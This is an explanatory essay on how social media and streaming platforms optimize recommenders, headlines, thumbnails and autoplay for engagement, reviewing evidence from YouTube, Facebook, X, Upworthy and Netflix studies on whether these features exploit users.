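In a deactivation study, researchers pay people to give up a platform and measure how they feel. The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues reports that four weeks without Facebook improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations. These experiments remove friends' messages and event invitations along with the recommender, so they can't show which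 part of the platform caused the improvement.

The payment people demand for leaving a platform also measures what it is worth to them. By such measures, single platforms generate between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus in the United States, according to the brief. Allcott and colleagues estimate that American social media users together lose about $20 billion a year to self-control problems. If both figures are right, people overuse social media but are still much better off for having it.

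Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, give a reason to doubt the larger figure. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, using a procedure that rewarded honest answers. Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed, but $39 and $37 if the other participating students at their university were being paid to leave too.

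Finally, the students priced a deactivation that would cover all participants at their university, themselves included. This time, the average user would pay $24 to have everyone taken off TikTok and $6 for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something. When the researchers repeated the procedure with navigation apps, users still wanted those apps to exist, so the method doesn't make every product look bad.

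Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who dislike a platform may be more willing to leave it. Students thought the mass Instagram deactivation had about a 45% chance of going ahead, so some may have answered less seriously. However, those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less.

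Unlike an attention exploit, a collective trap can hold people who have perfect self-control, because each of them would suffer from being the only one absent. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they still used it, and the most common answer was fear of missing out.

Teenagers in Australia, which bans social media for children under 16, seem to face the same problem. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied with the ban, but two-thirds would have to comply before young teenagers considered complying worthwhile. Wishing that a platform would disappear is therefore weak evidence that its recommender exploits anyone.

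### Are reflective answers any better?

Some observers trust behavior more than any of these tests. *Revealed and Stated Preferences*, a critical blog post, quotes the business analyst Ben Thompson, who wrote that for Facebook's services what users do is "a far more powerful indicator" than what they say they want. He is probably right about predicting what users will do next, but that doesn't settle whether they will be glad they did it.

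*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) compares recommenders to software that learns to read X-rays by imitating a radiologist's on-the-spot diagnoses. A hospital would want the radiologist's considered judgment instead.

The objection that considered judgments are biased too is harder to answer. People may say they want serious news because it sounds respectable, and then feel guilty about watching comedy they enjoy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan stipulate that the reflective system holds the user's actual preferences. Agan and colleagues use the same shorthand but concede that nobody can know a person's "true" preferences for certain.

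Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by asking participants to build a feed for a fictional person instead of for themselves. That may spare them embarrassment, but it could also encourage them to choose what seems proper for someone else.

Agan and colleagues have a better defense. Their participants didn't know that the study concerned race, and when the researchers asked 50 of them, none guessed it. Users would have had to keep a running tally across dozens of posts to hide a preference for their own group. Agan and colleagues also argue that a wish to look unbiased should have distorted their results for friend suggestions too. This is less convincing, because for friend suggestions they asked how familiar each person was, and users have little reason to distort their answers to that question.

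The limits experiment is the hardest to dismiss as mere talk. Allcott and colleagues note that people kept their limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used them more tended to report more addiction and a stronger wish to cut back. In a separate choice, 24% said they valued the payments for reduced use more because they wanted an incentive to cut back. It is hard to say that people don't really hold a norm against screen time if they will give up money to follow it, even though some may have absorbed it from society.

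It seems safe to conclude that people would choose in advance not to spend a considerable part of their time on social media, and that the amount varies widely between people. Any precise estimate of that share is much less certain. Comparisons between randomly assigned versions of a product are more reliable, because a constant bias cancels out. If everyone overstates their regret by two points on a ten-point scale, the difference between the groups stays the same. The bias remains a problem only if one version contains more of what people are embarrassed to enjoy.

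In their brief, Allcott and colleagues call an individual feature addictive if people would choose in advance to go without it but use it when it is available. They call it merely engaging if people would choose in advance to keep it.

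## Why did platforms move from clicks to watch time to surveys?

In early 2011, YouTube's engineers set its recommender to maximize clicks, and the site's view counts rose sharply. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the team then noticed users switching from video to video instead of finishing long ones, partly because the system often recommended poor matches. In a later post for YouTube, Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations, described someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. The person clicks a video whose title and thumbnail seem to promise it, but finds a fan in a bedroom talking about the match, and the next video is the same. Each of these videos counts as a view, so a system that maximizes clicks scores higher when a user opens five wrong videos than when the first one is right.

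Creators had adapted to YouTube's use of views as a target. When the company explained in 2012 why it was giving up that target, it mentioned "cleavage thumbnails" as something the old system had rewarded. It switched suggested videos to watch time that March and then began doing the same for search results.

### From clicks to minutes

Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times:

| | Video A | Video B |
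|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Average time watched per click | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Total time watched | 50 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Time watched per impression | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |

A system that maximizes clicks prefers video A by 2.5 to 1. One that maximizes watch time prefers video B by 4 to 1.

To rank by watch time, a recommender has to predict it before anyone clicks. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) summarizes the method that Covington and co-authors published for YouTube that year. They adapted logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The ordinary version would learn the odds of a click, which for video A are 100 clicks to 900 non-clicks. YouTube's version counts each clicked impression in proportion to how long the user watched, so the model learns something else:

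odds = total time watched ÷ impressions without a click

For video B this gives 200 ÷ 960, or 0.208 minutes, which is close to the true average of 0.2 minutes per impression. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) shows that the odds equal the expected watch time divided by (1 − click rate), so with a click rate of around 1%, the estimate is only about 1% too high. *CREAD* (2024) points out that this approximation fails in short-video feeds, where videos play automatically. If 900 of 1,000 impressions counted as plays, the formula would overstate watch time tenfold.

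Views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube added watch time to its ranking, but the company kept the change. YouTube said at the time that total viewing rose immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total viewing time had fallen, while the average view had lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. With 20% fewer views, that increase in length would mean about 7% less watching, so a short-run fall is plausible, although the figures may cover different months. According to YouTube's own account, cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the change increased long-run retention, meaning how many users keep coming back.

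Ranking by watch time made misleading thumbnails less effective, but they could still help a video. If a lurid thumbnail doubled video B's clicks to 80 but cut the average view to 3 minutes, its total watch time would still rise from 200 minutes to 240. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) identifies two other problems with watch time: longer videos collect more minutes whether or not people like them better, and people spend some time on videos that don't interest them. Some creators started padding their videos. YouTube warned them that this could backfire, because it was optimizing for the length of the whole viewing session.

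The larger problem was that people could watch for hours and regret it. Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, worried that too many users felt their nightly hours of sports highlights and makeup tutorials were a waste, Arab News reported in 2017. Goodrow admitted to staying up late watching random videos. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan describe this problem in their model of impulse and reflection.

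### Predicting answers to surveys that nobody took

YouTube next tried to fix its metrics by surveying users. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that a spokeswoman dated the shift to "satisfaction" to 2016. By the end of 2017, the company was surveying nearly 10% of its users. In one version of the survey, users rated a video from the past week as "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". YouTube later described "valued watchtime", which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five.

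Most people never rate most videos, so YouTube trains a model on the survey answers it has and uses it to predict the rest. Suppose 70% of surveyed viewers who finished a video and shared it gave it at least four stars, compared with 40% of those who finished it and did nothing else. If the recommender predicts that another user will finish and share a video, it can estimate a 70% chance that they would give it at least four stars, even if they have never seen a survey. Real models combine many more signals. YouTube checks the predictions against survey answers it kept out of the training data.

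Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey in which Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for who sees the survey and who responds, then converts each one to a yes or a no. It trains a small model to predict these answers from the main recommender's existing predictions of user behavior and some new data about users and videos. The small model's output is one term in the ranking score and also helps select candidate videos.

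Judging by user surveys, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's older rules of thumb flagged as matching a user's interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2%, and the share of all true matches that were identified rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Engagement and approval would rise together like this if the change produced better matches.

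Still, more than a third of the model's positive predictions are wrong. Because it relies heavily on predicted behavior, it may also be poor at distinguishing a good video from one that viewers regret watching if both get the same clicks, shares and viewing time from the same kinds of people.

Cunningham and colleagues drew on a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms. Five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items. One reported that its predictions of users' answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, which means they explain about 4% of the variation. This correlation is far below the level El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider safe for strong selection when errors are heavy-tailed. But individual answers are noisy, so the predictions may correlate more strongly with a person's average satisfaction.

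Survey answers also depend on the question. Workshop participants said that "worth your time" sets a low bar, and that it is hard to get people to give anything except a 4 or a 5. Perhaps for that reason, one YouTube survey offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as directly reflecting a user's true satisfaction. That seems too generous, because the answers are still a proxy for satisfaction, though a better one than clicks.

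### Optimizing satisfaction over many visits

YouTube has since made satisfaction a long-term target. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a small neural network that replaced the formula YouTube had used to combine its predictions. For each video, the network estimates the chance that the user will click on it, the chance that the user will leave the list at that point, and the "lift", which is how much more satisfaction will follow in the long run if the user clicks than if they leave. In its full version, the system ranks videos by:

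score = click chance ÷ (click chance + leaving chance) × lift

Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of driving the user away and a lift of 4. Its score is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Another video has the same 10% chance of a click, a 2.5% chance of driving the user away and a lift of 3. Its score is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so it ranks first.

An early version of the system raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and accounting for the chance that users would leave the list raised it by another 0.66%. These gains are small, and the system was judged by much the same measure it had learned to raise. Wu and colleagues also tested a version that ignored what users would do if they left the list. Satisfaction credited to recommendations on the watch page, where videos play, rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across all of YouTube fell by 0.46%. Presumably, the page was being credited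 for viewing that would have happened elsewhere on the site, so even a satisfaction target can go wrong if it covers too little of the site.

The system uses reinforcement learning and runs on YouTube's watch page, homepage and short-video feed, Shorts. This makes YouTube's recommender, one of the biggest in the world, an exception to De Pasquale and colleagues' description of such methods as largely experimental.

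### Facebook's points for conversation

In 2017, Facebook was trying to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to each other. It had recently added five emoji reactions to the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". Internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) show that the ranking score counted each reaction as five likes. Facebook reasoned that a reaction signals a stronger response than a like because it takes slightly more effort. Replies counted for up to 30 likes. Comments and replies were also central to "meaningful social interactions", the metric Facebook made the goal of its feed in 2018.

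Under the 2017 weights, a post expected to draw 100 likes would score 100 from them, while one expected to draw 10 likes and 20 angry reactions would score 110. Facebook treated an angry reaction as a reason to show users more such posts, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that users could click "angry" to signal dislike.

In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of each emoji reaction to that of four likes. The next year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed treating the emoji differently, but the company rejected the idea at the last minute. In 2020, it cut the weight of all the reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook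 didn't change.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to how Merrill and Oremus framed the story, and the numbers partly support the objection. Facebook had given every reaction, including "love", the same weight as five likes. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for likes. After weighting, "angry" was worth about 2 billion likes a week and "love" 55 billion. The weight could still matter a great deal for the minority of posts that mostly made people angry.

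Other weights could be gamed more directly. Until 2020, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. To promote live video, Facebook gave it a weight of up to 600, which helped several poor-quality videos go viral extremely quickly.

Facebook also set no upper limit on scores, which led to a clear case of extremal failure. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as high as a billion. Facebook's standard penalty for bad posts was to halve their scores, which made no practical difference to posts that scored so high.

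In another internal analysis, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, users were less likely than average to rate the 1–2% of posts with the widest reach as "good for the world", and more likely to rate them as "bad for the world". That fits a heavy-tailed gap between engagement and value, where rare extreme posts are exceptionally engaging but not exceptionally good. However, a post that users consider good for the world isn't necessarily one they are glad to have seen.

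The 2018 change had little measurable benefit for users. In a holdback experiment that year, it raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months.

### The weights Twitter and X published

Twitter released the weights for its feed in 2023. A predicted like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1 and a reply for 13.5, so one reply was worth 27 likes. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted for 75. Blocking, muting or asking to see less counted for −74, and a report for −369. A predicted 1% chance of a reply added 0.135 points to a post's score, and a predicted 1 in 2,700 chance of a report cancelled that out.

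PPC Land notes that X left the real weights out of its 2025 code and redacted them in its January 2026 release. X published them again in August 2026, with a lower reply weight of 5.0.

Facebook and Twitter probably both gave replies large weights because replies predict that people will come back. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that high-effort behavior, such as writing a long comment rather than a short one, tends to matter most for long-term retention. But a weight on replies treats an insult the same as a thank-you. Negative weights correct for this only if people complain, and few do. On Facebook, users gave negative feedback about 0.5% as often as positive reactions. Even so, when Facebook used this sparse feedback to predict what people would dislike, its "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%.

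### Do better signals have to pay for themselves?

The word "maximize" is ambiguous here because a company may use different metrics for different decisions. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the metrics in a company's ranking score from those it uses to decide whether to launch a change after a week or two of testing, to judge a team's work over 6 to 12 months, and to judge the company as a whole. A company can therefore rank its feed partly by predicted survey answers while using retention to decide whether to keep those predictions in the formula.

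Using some signals can reduce engagement in a short test but increase it later. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules, mainly affecting clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos in 2015, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. A company that judged either change by a two-week test could easily have made the wrong choice.

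The evidence for surveys is thinner. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but others didn't, depending on the wording and how they measured retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the question in 2024. Meta has since reported that every use of its survey model improved its main retention metric, but didn't say by how much.

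By 2026, YouTube said it was aiming for long-term value to users, which it judges by whether people return and feel they got value from the platform. In a September interview covered by PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, who runs growth and discovery at YouTube, said the company doesn't want to assume all watch time is valuable, since a viewer may stay for a payoff that never comes. He also said the importance of each signal varies by person and device.

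However, YouTube still uses watch time per impression, the measure that favored video B, to pick the winner when creators test different titles and thumbnails. In June 2026, it also replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart, which removed an easy way for viewers to express displeasure. Mozilla had already argued that YouTube still put engagement ahead of well-being despite its talk of satisfaction.

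Netflix's public research still treats more viewing as a sign of better service. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) uses total plays to test whether improved recommendations serve users better, on the grounds that people play a title only if they prefer it to doing something else. That assumption fails when people act on impulse. Aridor and colleagues, all Netflix employees at the time, say the metrics they used aren't the core ones the company optimizes for.

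This suggests that firms mostly adopt better signals when they expect them to help retention. The public record may exaggerate the pattern, because companies have more reason to publish changes that improved both satisfaction and retention than to admit they shelved one that users preferred. There are also apparent exceptions, such as Facebook's decision in 2021 to stop promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares. In 2019, YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos such as conspiracy theories. This cut by 70% the time US viewers spent watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers didn't subscribe to. But many advertisers avoid such videos, and Goodrow wrote that "responsibility is good for business".

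### Did the repairs remove exploits or move them?

Setting the weight of anger to zero seems to have removed something bad without reducing activity. If so, the weight can't have been adding much engagement overall, and it looks more like a mistake by the company than a potent exploit of its users. The move from clicks to watch time is a better example of a real exploit becoming less effective. YouTube gave up a fifth of its views, many of them presumably clicks that people regretted within seconds. Content that could hold people after the click remained profitable, whether or not they were later glad they had stayed.

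Surveys address that problem but create another by making approval the target. If a viewer calls a video about a faked moon landing one of the best of the week, YouTube recommends it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow conceded this in 2017, saying that people "report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". Bergen and Shaw add that devoted fans give glowing answers about their favorite stars, and that organized groups submit bad ratings to punish videos. YouTube responded by having human evaluators judge accuracy and potential harm, then training software to imitate them. On some topics, the ratings of this small group now override those of viewers.

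The moon-landing case bears on the claim that what holds for attention also holds for judgment, because the system learns from what people sincerely endorse, but it is weak evidence. The hoax videos already existed, and the recommender only learned who already liked them. Nothing in YouTube's account indicates that it found a new way to convince anyone.

Retention, which the companies use to check the other signals, has the same kind of weakness. It penalizes content that eventually drives people away, which is why clickbait did worse in the longer tests. But it can't distinguish satisfied users from people who come back out of habit or because their friends are there. It would count the students who would have paid to see TikTok disappear from their university as satisfied.

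## What did headline and thumbnail testing find?

In a headline test, a publisher randomly shows readers different headlines for the same article and counts the clicks on each. The largest public record of such tests comes from Upworthy, a US website launched in 2012 to promote "stuff that matters". When Upworthy was at its peak, Facebook users shared its articles more often than those of all mainstream US media combined. In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released every test the site ran from January 2013 to April 2015. The 32,487 tests compared 150,817 packages, each a headline with an image. The packages were shown to visitors 538 million times and drew 8.2 million clicks.

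*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports that editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They tested the most promising few, watched the results on a dashboard, stopped when they felt they had seen enough, and usually published the winner. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes an early success in which a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" was renamed "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got" and attracted 17 million views under the new title.

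Visitors were shown packages at random, so the tests are good evidence about what draws clicks, though a software fault spoiled the randomization of some tests between June 2013 and January 2014. The tests are much weaker evidence about exploits, because the archive doesn't record whether readers were glad they had clicked.

### Negative words

Robertson and colleagues registered their predictions before they received most of the data. After filtering, they had 12,448 tests of 53,699 headlines, with over 205 million impressions. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or one extra click for every 3,100 impressions.

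Robertson and colleagues expected words of anger, fear and sadness to attract clicks and words of joy to deter them. Sadness and joy had the expected effects, but fear lowered the click rate and the result for anger was inconclusive. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more for what people share in public than for what they choose to read in private. Moralizing words also lowered the click rate, although an exploratory analysis linked outrage and disapproval to more clicks.

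Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, used features such as emotional words, pronouns and length to predict the winner in each of 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines. Their model was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and only 58.3% of the time among the pairs with the largest differences in click rate. Negative words helped headlines in this analysis too, but positive words had no clear effect.

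Upworthy's writers used slightly more positive words than negative ones throughout. Either they cared about the site's upbeat brand, or they had not learned about an effect this small despite running thousands of tests.

### The curiosity gap

Upworthy was better known for headlines that withheld information. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a paper on clickbait in Spanish news, defines clickbait by this practice of deliberately leaving something out so that readers will click to learn it. Withholding a fact is closer to an attention exploit than using a sad word is, since many readers would presumably prefer to have the fact in the headline.

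Curiosity headlines don't reliably outperform plain summaries. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine earlier results from lab and field experiments that compared the two. Curiosity headlines did worse in three and better in two, and the other four found no detectable difference. In a field test reported in *The curiosity effect* (Scacco and Muddiman, 2019), readers of nine local newspaper websites favored summaries.

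Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the effect of vagueness on clicks depends on how much a headline already gives away. They analyzed 8,977 Upworthy tests, scoring headlines for concreteness on a scale where "tomato" scores 5, the maximum, and "idea" scores 1.62. Vaguer headlines got more clicks in tests whose headlines were concrete on average, a range covering 50.9% of the tests, and fewer clicks in tests whose headlines were already vague, a range covering 8.7%. There was no clear effect in between.

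Even at the extremes, the differences were small. In the most concrete tests, the model predicts a click rate of 1.17% for a vaguer headline and 1.06% for a more concrete one, or one extra click for every 900 impressions. In the vaguest tests, it predicts 0.86% for the vaguer headline and 0.91% for the more concrete one. An editor who kept making headlines vaguer would therefore start losing clicks. The turning point may be different for other publishers, because Upworthy's visitors may have been unusually fond of vague headlines.

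### Why winners look better than they are

A publisher can profit from testing headlines without understanding why one beats another. The gain depends on how much the headlines really differ in performance and how much of the measured difference is luck.

The median Upworthy test had 4 packages, 14,342 impressions and 201 clicks, according to *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024). That is about 50 clicks per package, and chance alone typically moves a count of 50 by about 7, or 14%. Suppose the packages' true click rates typically differ from their average by 10%. If both the true differences and the noise follow bell curves, then:

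winner's apparent lead = m × √(t² + n²)

winner's true lead = m × t² ÷ √(t² + n²)

Both leads are relative to the average package. Here t is the typical true difference (10%), n is the noise (14%), and m is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws tends to be above the average. The value of m is about 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.97 for 25 draws.

| Test | Apparent lead | True lead |
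|---|---|---|
| 4 identical packages | 14% | 0% |
| 4 packages, typical traffic | 18% | 6% |
| 4 packages, ten times the traffic | 11% | 9% |
| 25 packages, typical traffic | about 70% | 5% |

In the typical test, the winner looks 18% better than average but is actually 6% better. Keeping it is still the right decision, because it is more likely than any other package to be the best. But adding up the apparent leads would make testing look three times as effective as it was. Testing all 25 headlines on the same traffic would exaggerate the winner's lead far more and produce a slightly smaller real gain, because each headline would get only about 8 clicks.

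Upworthy's methods probably added to the exaggeration. *LOLA* (2024) notes that the company didn't calculate in advance how much traffic a test needed. Editors who decide when to stop a test while watching its results will tend to stop when a favorite is doing well by chance. The gains from headline tests also don't accumulate as gains from testing changes to an app can, because every new story needs new headlines.

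### Netflix chooses a picture for each viewer

Netflix's *The power of a picture* reports that the company's research in early 2014 found that artwork took up over 82% of members' focus while they browsed, and that they considered each title for an average of 1.8 seconds. Engadget's *Netflix knows which video thumbnails you're likely to click* (2016) reported that, in Netflix's early image tests, members were more likely to click on pictures with faces, the fewer the better, and villains worked well for action films and children's shows.

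Netflix then began choosing images for each member with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that takes the viewer into account. *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (Basilico, 2018) first explains the simpler version, which ignores the viewer. Suppose one image for a show has led to 2 plays in 4 showings, another to 1 in 3, and another to none in 2. For each image, the software keeps a range of plausible play rates, which is wide because there is little data. It draws a random value from each range, say 0.38, 0.59 and 0.18, and shows the image with the highest value.

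In this example, the image with 1 play in 3 showings wins the draw, even though another image has a better record. If the member plays the show, the winning image's record improves to 2 in 4, and its later draws tend to be higher. Images that keep failing to get plays win the draw less and less often. Engineers call this method Thompson sampling.

The contextual version also uses information about the member, the device and the page. According to Dezeen's *Netflix targets different film artworks to suit users' viewing habits*, the image for *Good Will Hunting* can depend on whether a member mostly watches romantic films. Such an image could mislead people about the kind of film it is. Netflix limits this by having creative staff supply the images and by treating an abandoned show as a bad outcome.

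Basilico reports that personalizing the pictures succeeded in an A/B test and helped lesser-known titles most. The gains were smaller than tests on past data had suggested, because a better picture for one show can lead viewers to play it instead of another.

*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that uses a numerical description of each image's content, so it can personalize images that nobody has clicked on yet. The previous models had only an ID number for each image. The new system also replaces five separate models for different image formats. In a month-long holdback experiment, it raised streaming hours by 0.184% compared with the previous personalized system.

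Kong and colleagues extrapolate this to roughly 350 million extra hours a year. For someone who watches two hours a day, that is 13 seconds a day. The annual figure is probably too high, because the experiment coincided with a redesign that made Netflix rely on an image format for which the old system had little data, and the old system would have improved as more data came in.

### Thumbnails on short and long videos

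For many short videos, the creator doesn't choose a thumbnail. Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe how Google picks one automatically on a major video platform. The software divides each video into segments and uses a model of visual quality to select the best frame from each. It then uses Thompson sampling to find which of these frames viewers respond to.

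Compared with a default frame from the middle of the video, this raised "satisfied" clicks per impression by 1.72% and satisfied visits by 0.78%, or about one more visit for every 128. "Satisfied" means that people watched for a while or did something like save the video, so the metric screens out some misleading frames without using viewer surveys.

Showing the candidate frames at random lowered satisfied clicks per impression by 0.86% compared with the default. Improving the quality model's choice of a single fixed frame raised every metric by less than 0.1%. Nearly all the gain therefore came from learning how viewers responded. This supports the premise that optimization finds what attracts viewers, although here it chose from fewer than ten frames already in each video.

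For longer videos, YouTube lets creators test up to three titles, thumbnails or combinations of the two for up to two weeks. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains that the version with the largest share of watch time wins, because a good thumbnail should also help viewers avoid "clicking on the wrong videos". While testing the tool with 50,000 channels, YouTube (2024) said that watch time reflects both whether people click and how long they stay. Like YouTube's own ranking, this rule penalizes clickbait that people abandon quickly, but not clickbait that keeps them watching.

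Creators can get around the rule with outside tools, but YouTube says many of these optimize only for click rate. It also tells creators that tests often end without a clear winner because the versions are too similar or too few people saw them.

### Action against clickbait

Other publishers copied Upworthy's style, and in March 2015 its co-founder Peter Koechley apologized, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". According to Matias and colleagues, Facebook announced in 2016 that it had changed its feed to show fewer posts in styles associated with Upworthy. YouTube had already switched from views to watch time, partly to stop rewarding misleading thumbnails.

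There is little public evidence of how well Facebook's change worked. The closest is an experiment in which Facebook loosened its quality rules, which eventually made users less active. Those rules also covered pages overloaded with ads, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of clickbait.

Upworthy's style seems to have been becoming less effective before Facebook's 2016 change. Robertson and colleagues found that later headlines got fewer clicks. In their model, a one-standard-deviation increase in the site's age lowered the odds of a click by about 27%, while the same increase in the share of negative words raised them by only 1.5%. They suggest that the style worked best while it was new to readers. But Upworthy didn't randomize when it published its stories, so changes in its audience or page layout may explain some of the decline.

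### Large levers or small biases?

The general techniques exploit small biases, and companies benefit by applying them many times. Upworthy reached about 50 million people a month in 2014. If each of them had seen one headline with an extra negative word, the site would have gained about 16,000 clicks, though hardly any of them would have acted differently.

Choosing between whole headlines can matter much more than adding a word. In one test, "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10%, and another headline for the same story had 0.66%. Gligorić and colleagues show a pair of headlines with click rates of 12.3% and 5.5%. Some of these gaps are luck, and the prediction results suggest that what makes a headline exceptional is hard to turn into a rule.

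Years of testing by Upworthy, a company famous for clickbait, didn't produce anything close to an irresistible headline. Among the more than 50,000 headlines that Robertson and colleagues analyzed, the highest click rate was 14.89%, and 99% had rates below 6%. Upworthy sometimes put its tests at the bottom of the page, so these rates include people who never saw the headline.

These averages could hide much larger effects on a few people. The Upworthy archive has no data on individuals, and the Netflix and Google papers report only overall changes. If 1% of Netflix members watched 22 minutes more a day and everyone else watched the same amount, the average increase would still be 13 seconds a day. That seems unlikely for a change in artwork, but the published figures can't rule it out.

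## Do autoplay and endless feeds keep people watching longer than they want?

Headlines and thumbnails influence what people open, while autoplay and infinite scroll influence when they stop. As a Netflix episode ends, a button for the next one appears, and if the viewer does nothing for five seconds, the next episode starts. With autoplay off, the button still appears, but the next episode starts only if the viewer presses it.

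Infinite scroll, usually credited to the designer Aza Raskin, works similarly in feeds. On a site divided into pages, readers who reach the bottom have to decide whether to open the next one. An infinite feed loads more posts before they get there. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) classes both autoplay and infinite scroll as ways of lulling users, because they remove natural stopping points.

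Other features prompt people to check again. With pull-to-refresh, a user drags the feed down and releases it to check for new posts. Users sometimes find something good and often find nothing, so critics compare the gesture to pulling the lever of a slot machine. Notifications reach people who have left the app.

In their model of impulse and reflection, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that autoplay makes content more moreish because it gives the reflective system less chance to regain control. They note that such conclusions rest on a designer's intuition about what a feature does and can't be established from behavioral data alone. Sessions would also get longer if autoplay only saved people the trouble of finding the remote.

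### Turning autoplay off

Schaffner and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, recruited 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week. A random half turned autoplay off, and the others left it on. The experiment lasted 10 to 17 days in the summer of 2023. Participants then handed over Netflix's records of what they had watched during the study and in the six months before it.

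Compared with the control group, people with autoplay turned off watched 21 fewer minutes a day, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. Before the study, participants had averaged about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. Turning autoplay off also added 24 seconds to the average gap between episodes. It had no clear effect on the time between sessions, so people apparently came back about as often but stopped sooner.

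A simplified example shows how much the moment between episodes matters. If every episode lasts 28 minutes, an average session of 56 minutes contains two episodes, so the viewer has a 50% chance of continuing after each one. An average session of 38 minutes corresponds to a chance of about 27%.

The 21-minute figure may be too high for ordinary use. Both groups watched more than usual during the study, perhaps because taking part reminded them of Netflix, but the group without autoplay increased its viewing less. At the participants' normal rate of slightly under one session a day, sessions 17.6 minutes shorter would save about 16 minutes a day. Participants also knew whether they had turned autoplay off, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

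The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. To judge whether the results could be due to chance, Schaffner and colleagues compared each group's viewing with its viewing in 164 earlier periods of the same length. These periods overlap heavily, and six months contains only about 16 separate periods of 11 days, so the researchers had much less information about normal fluctuations than 164 separate periods would have given them.

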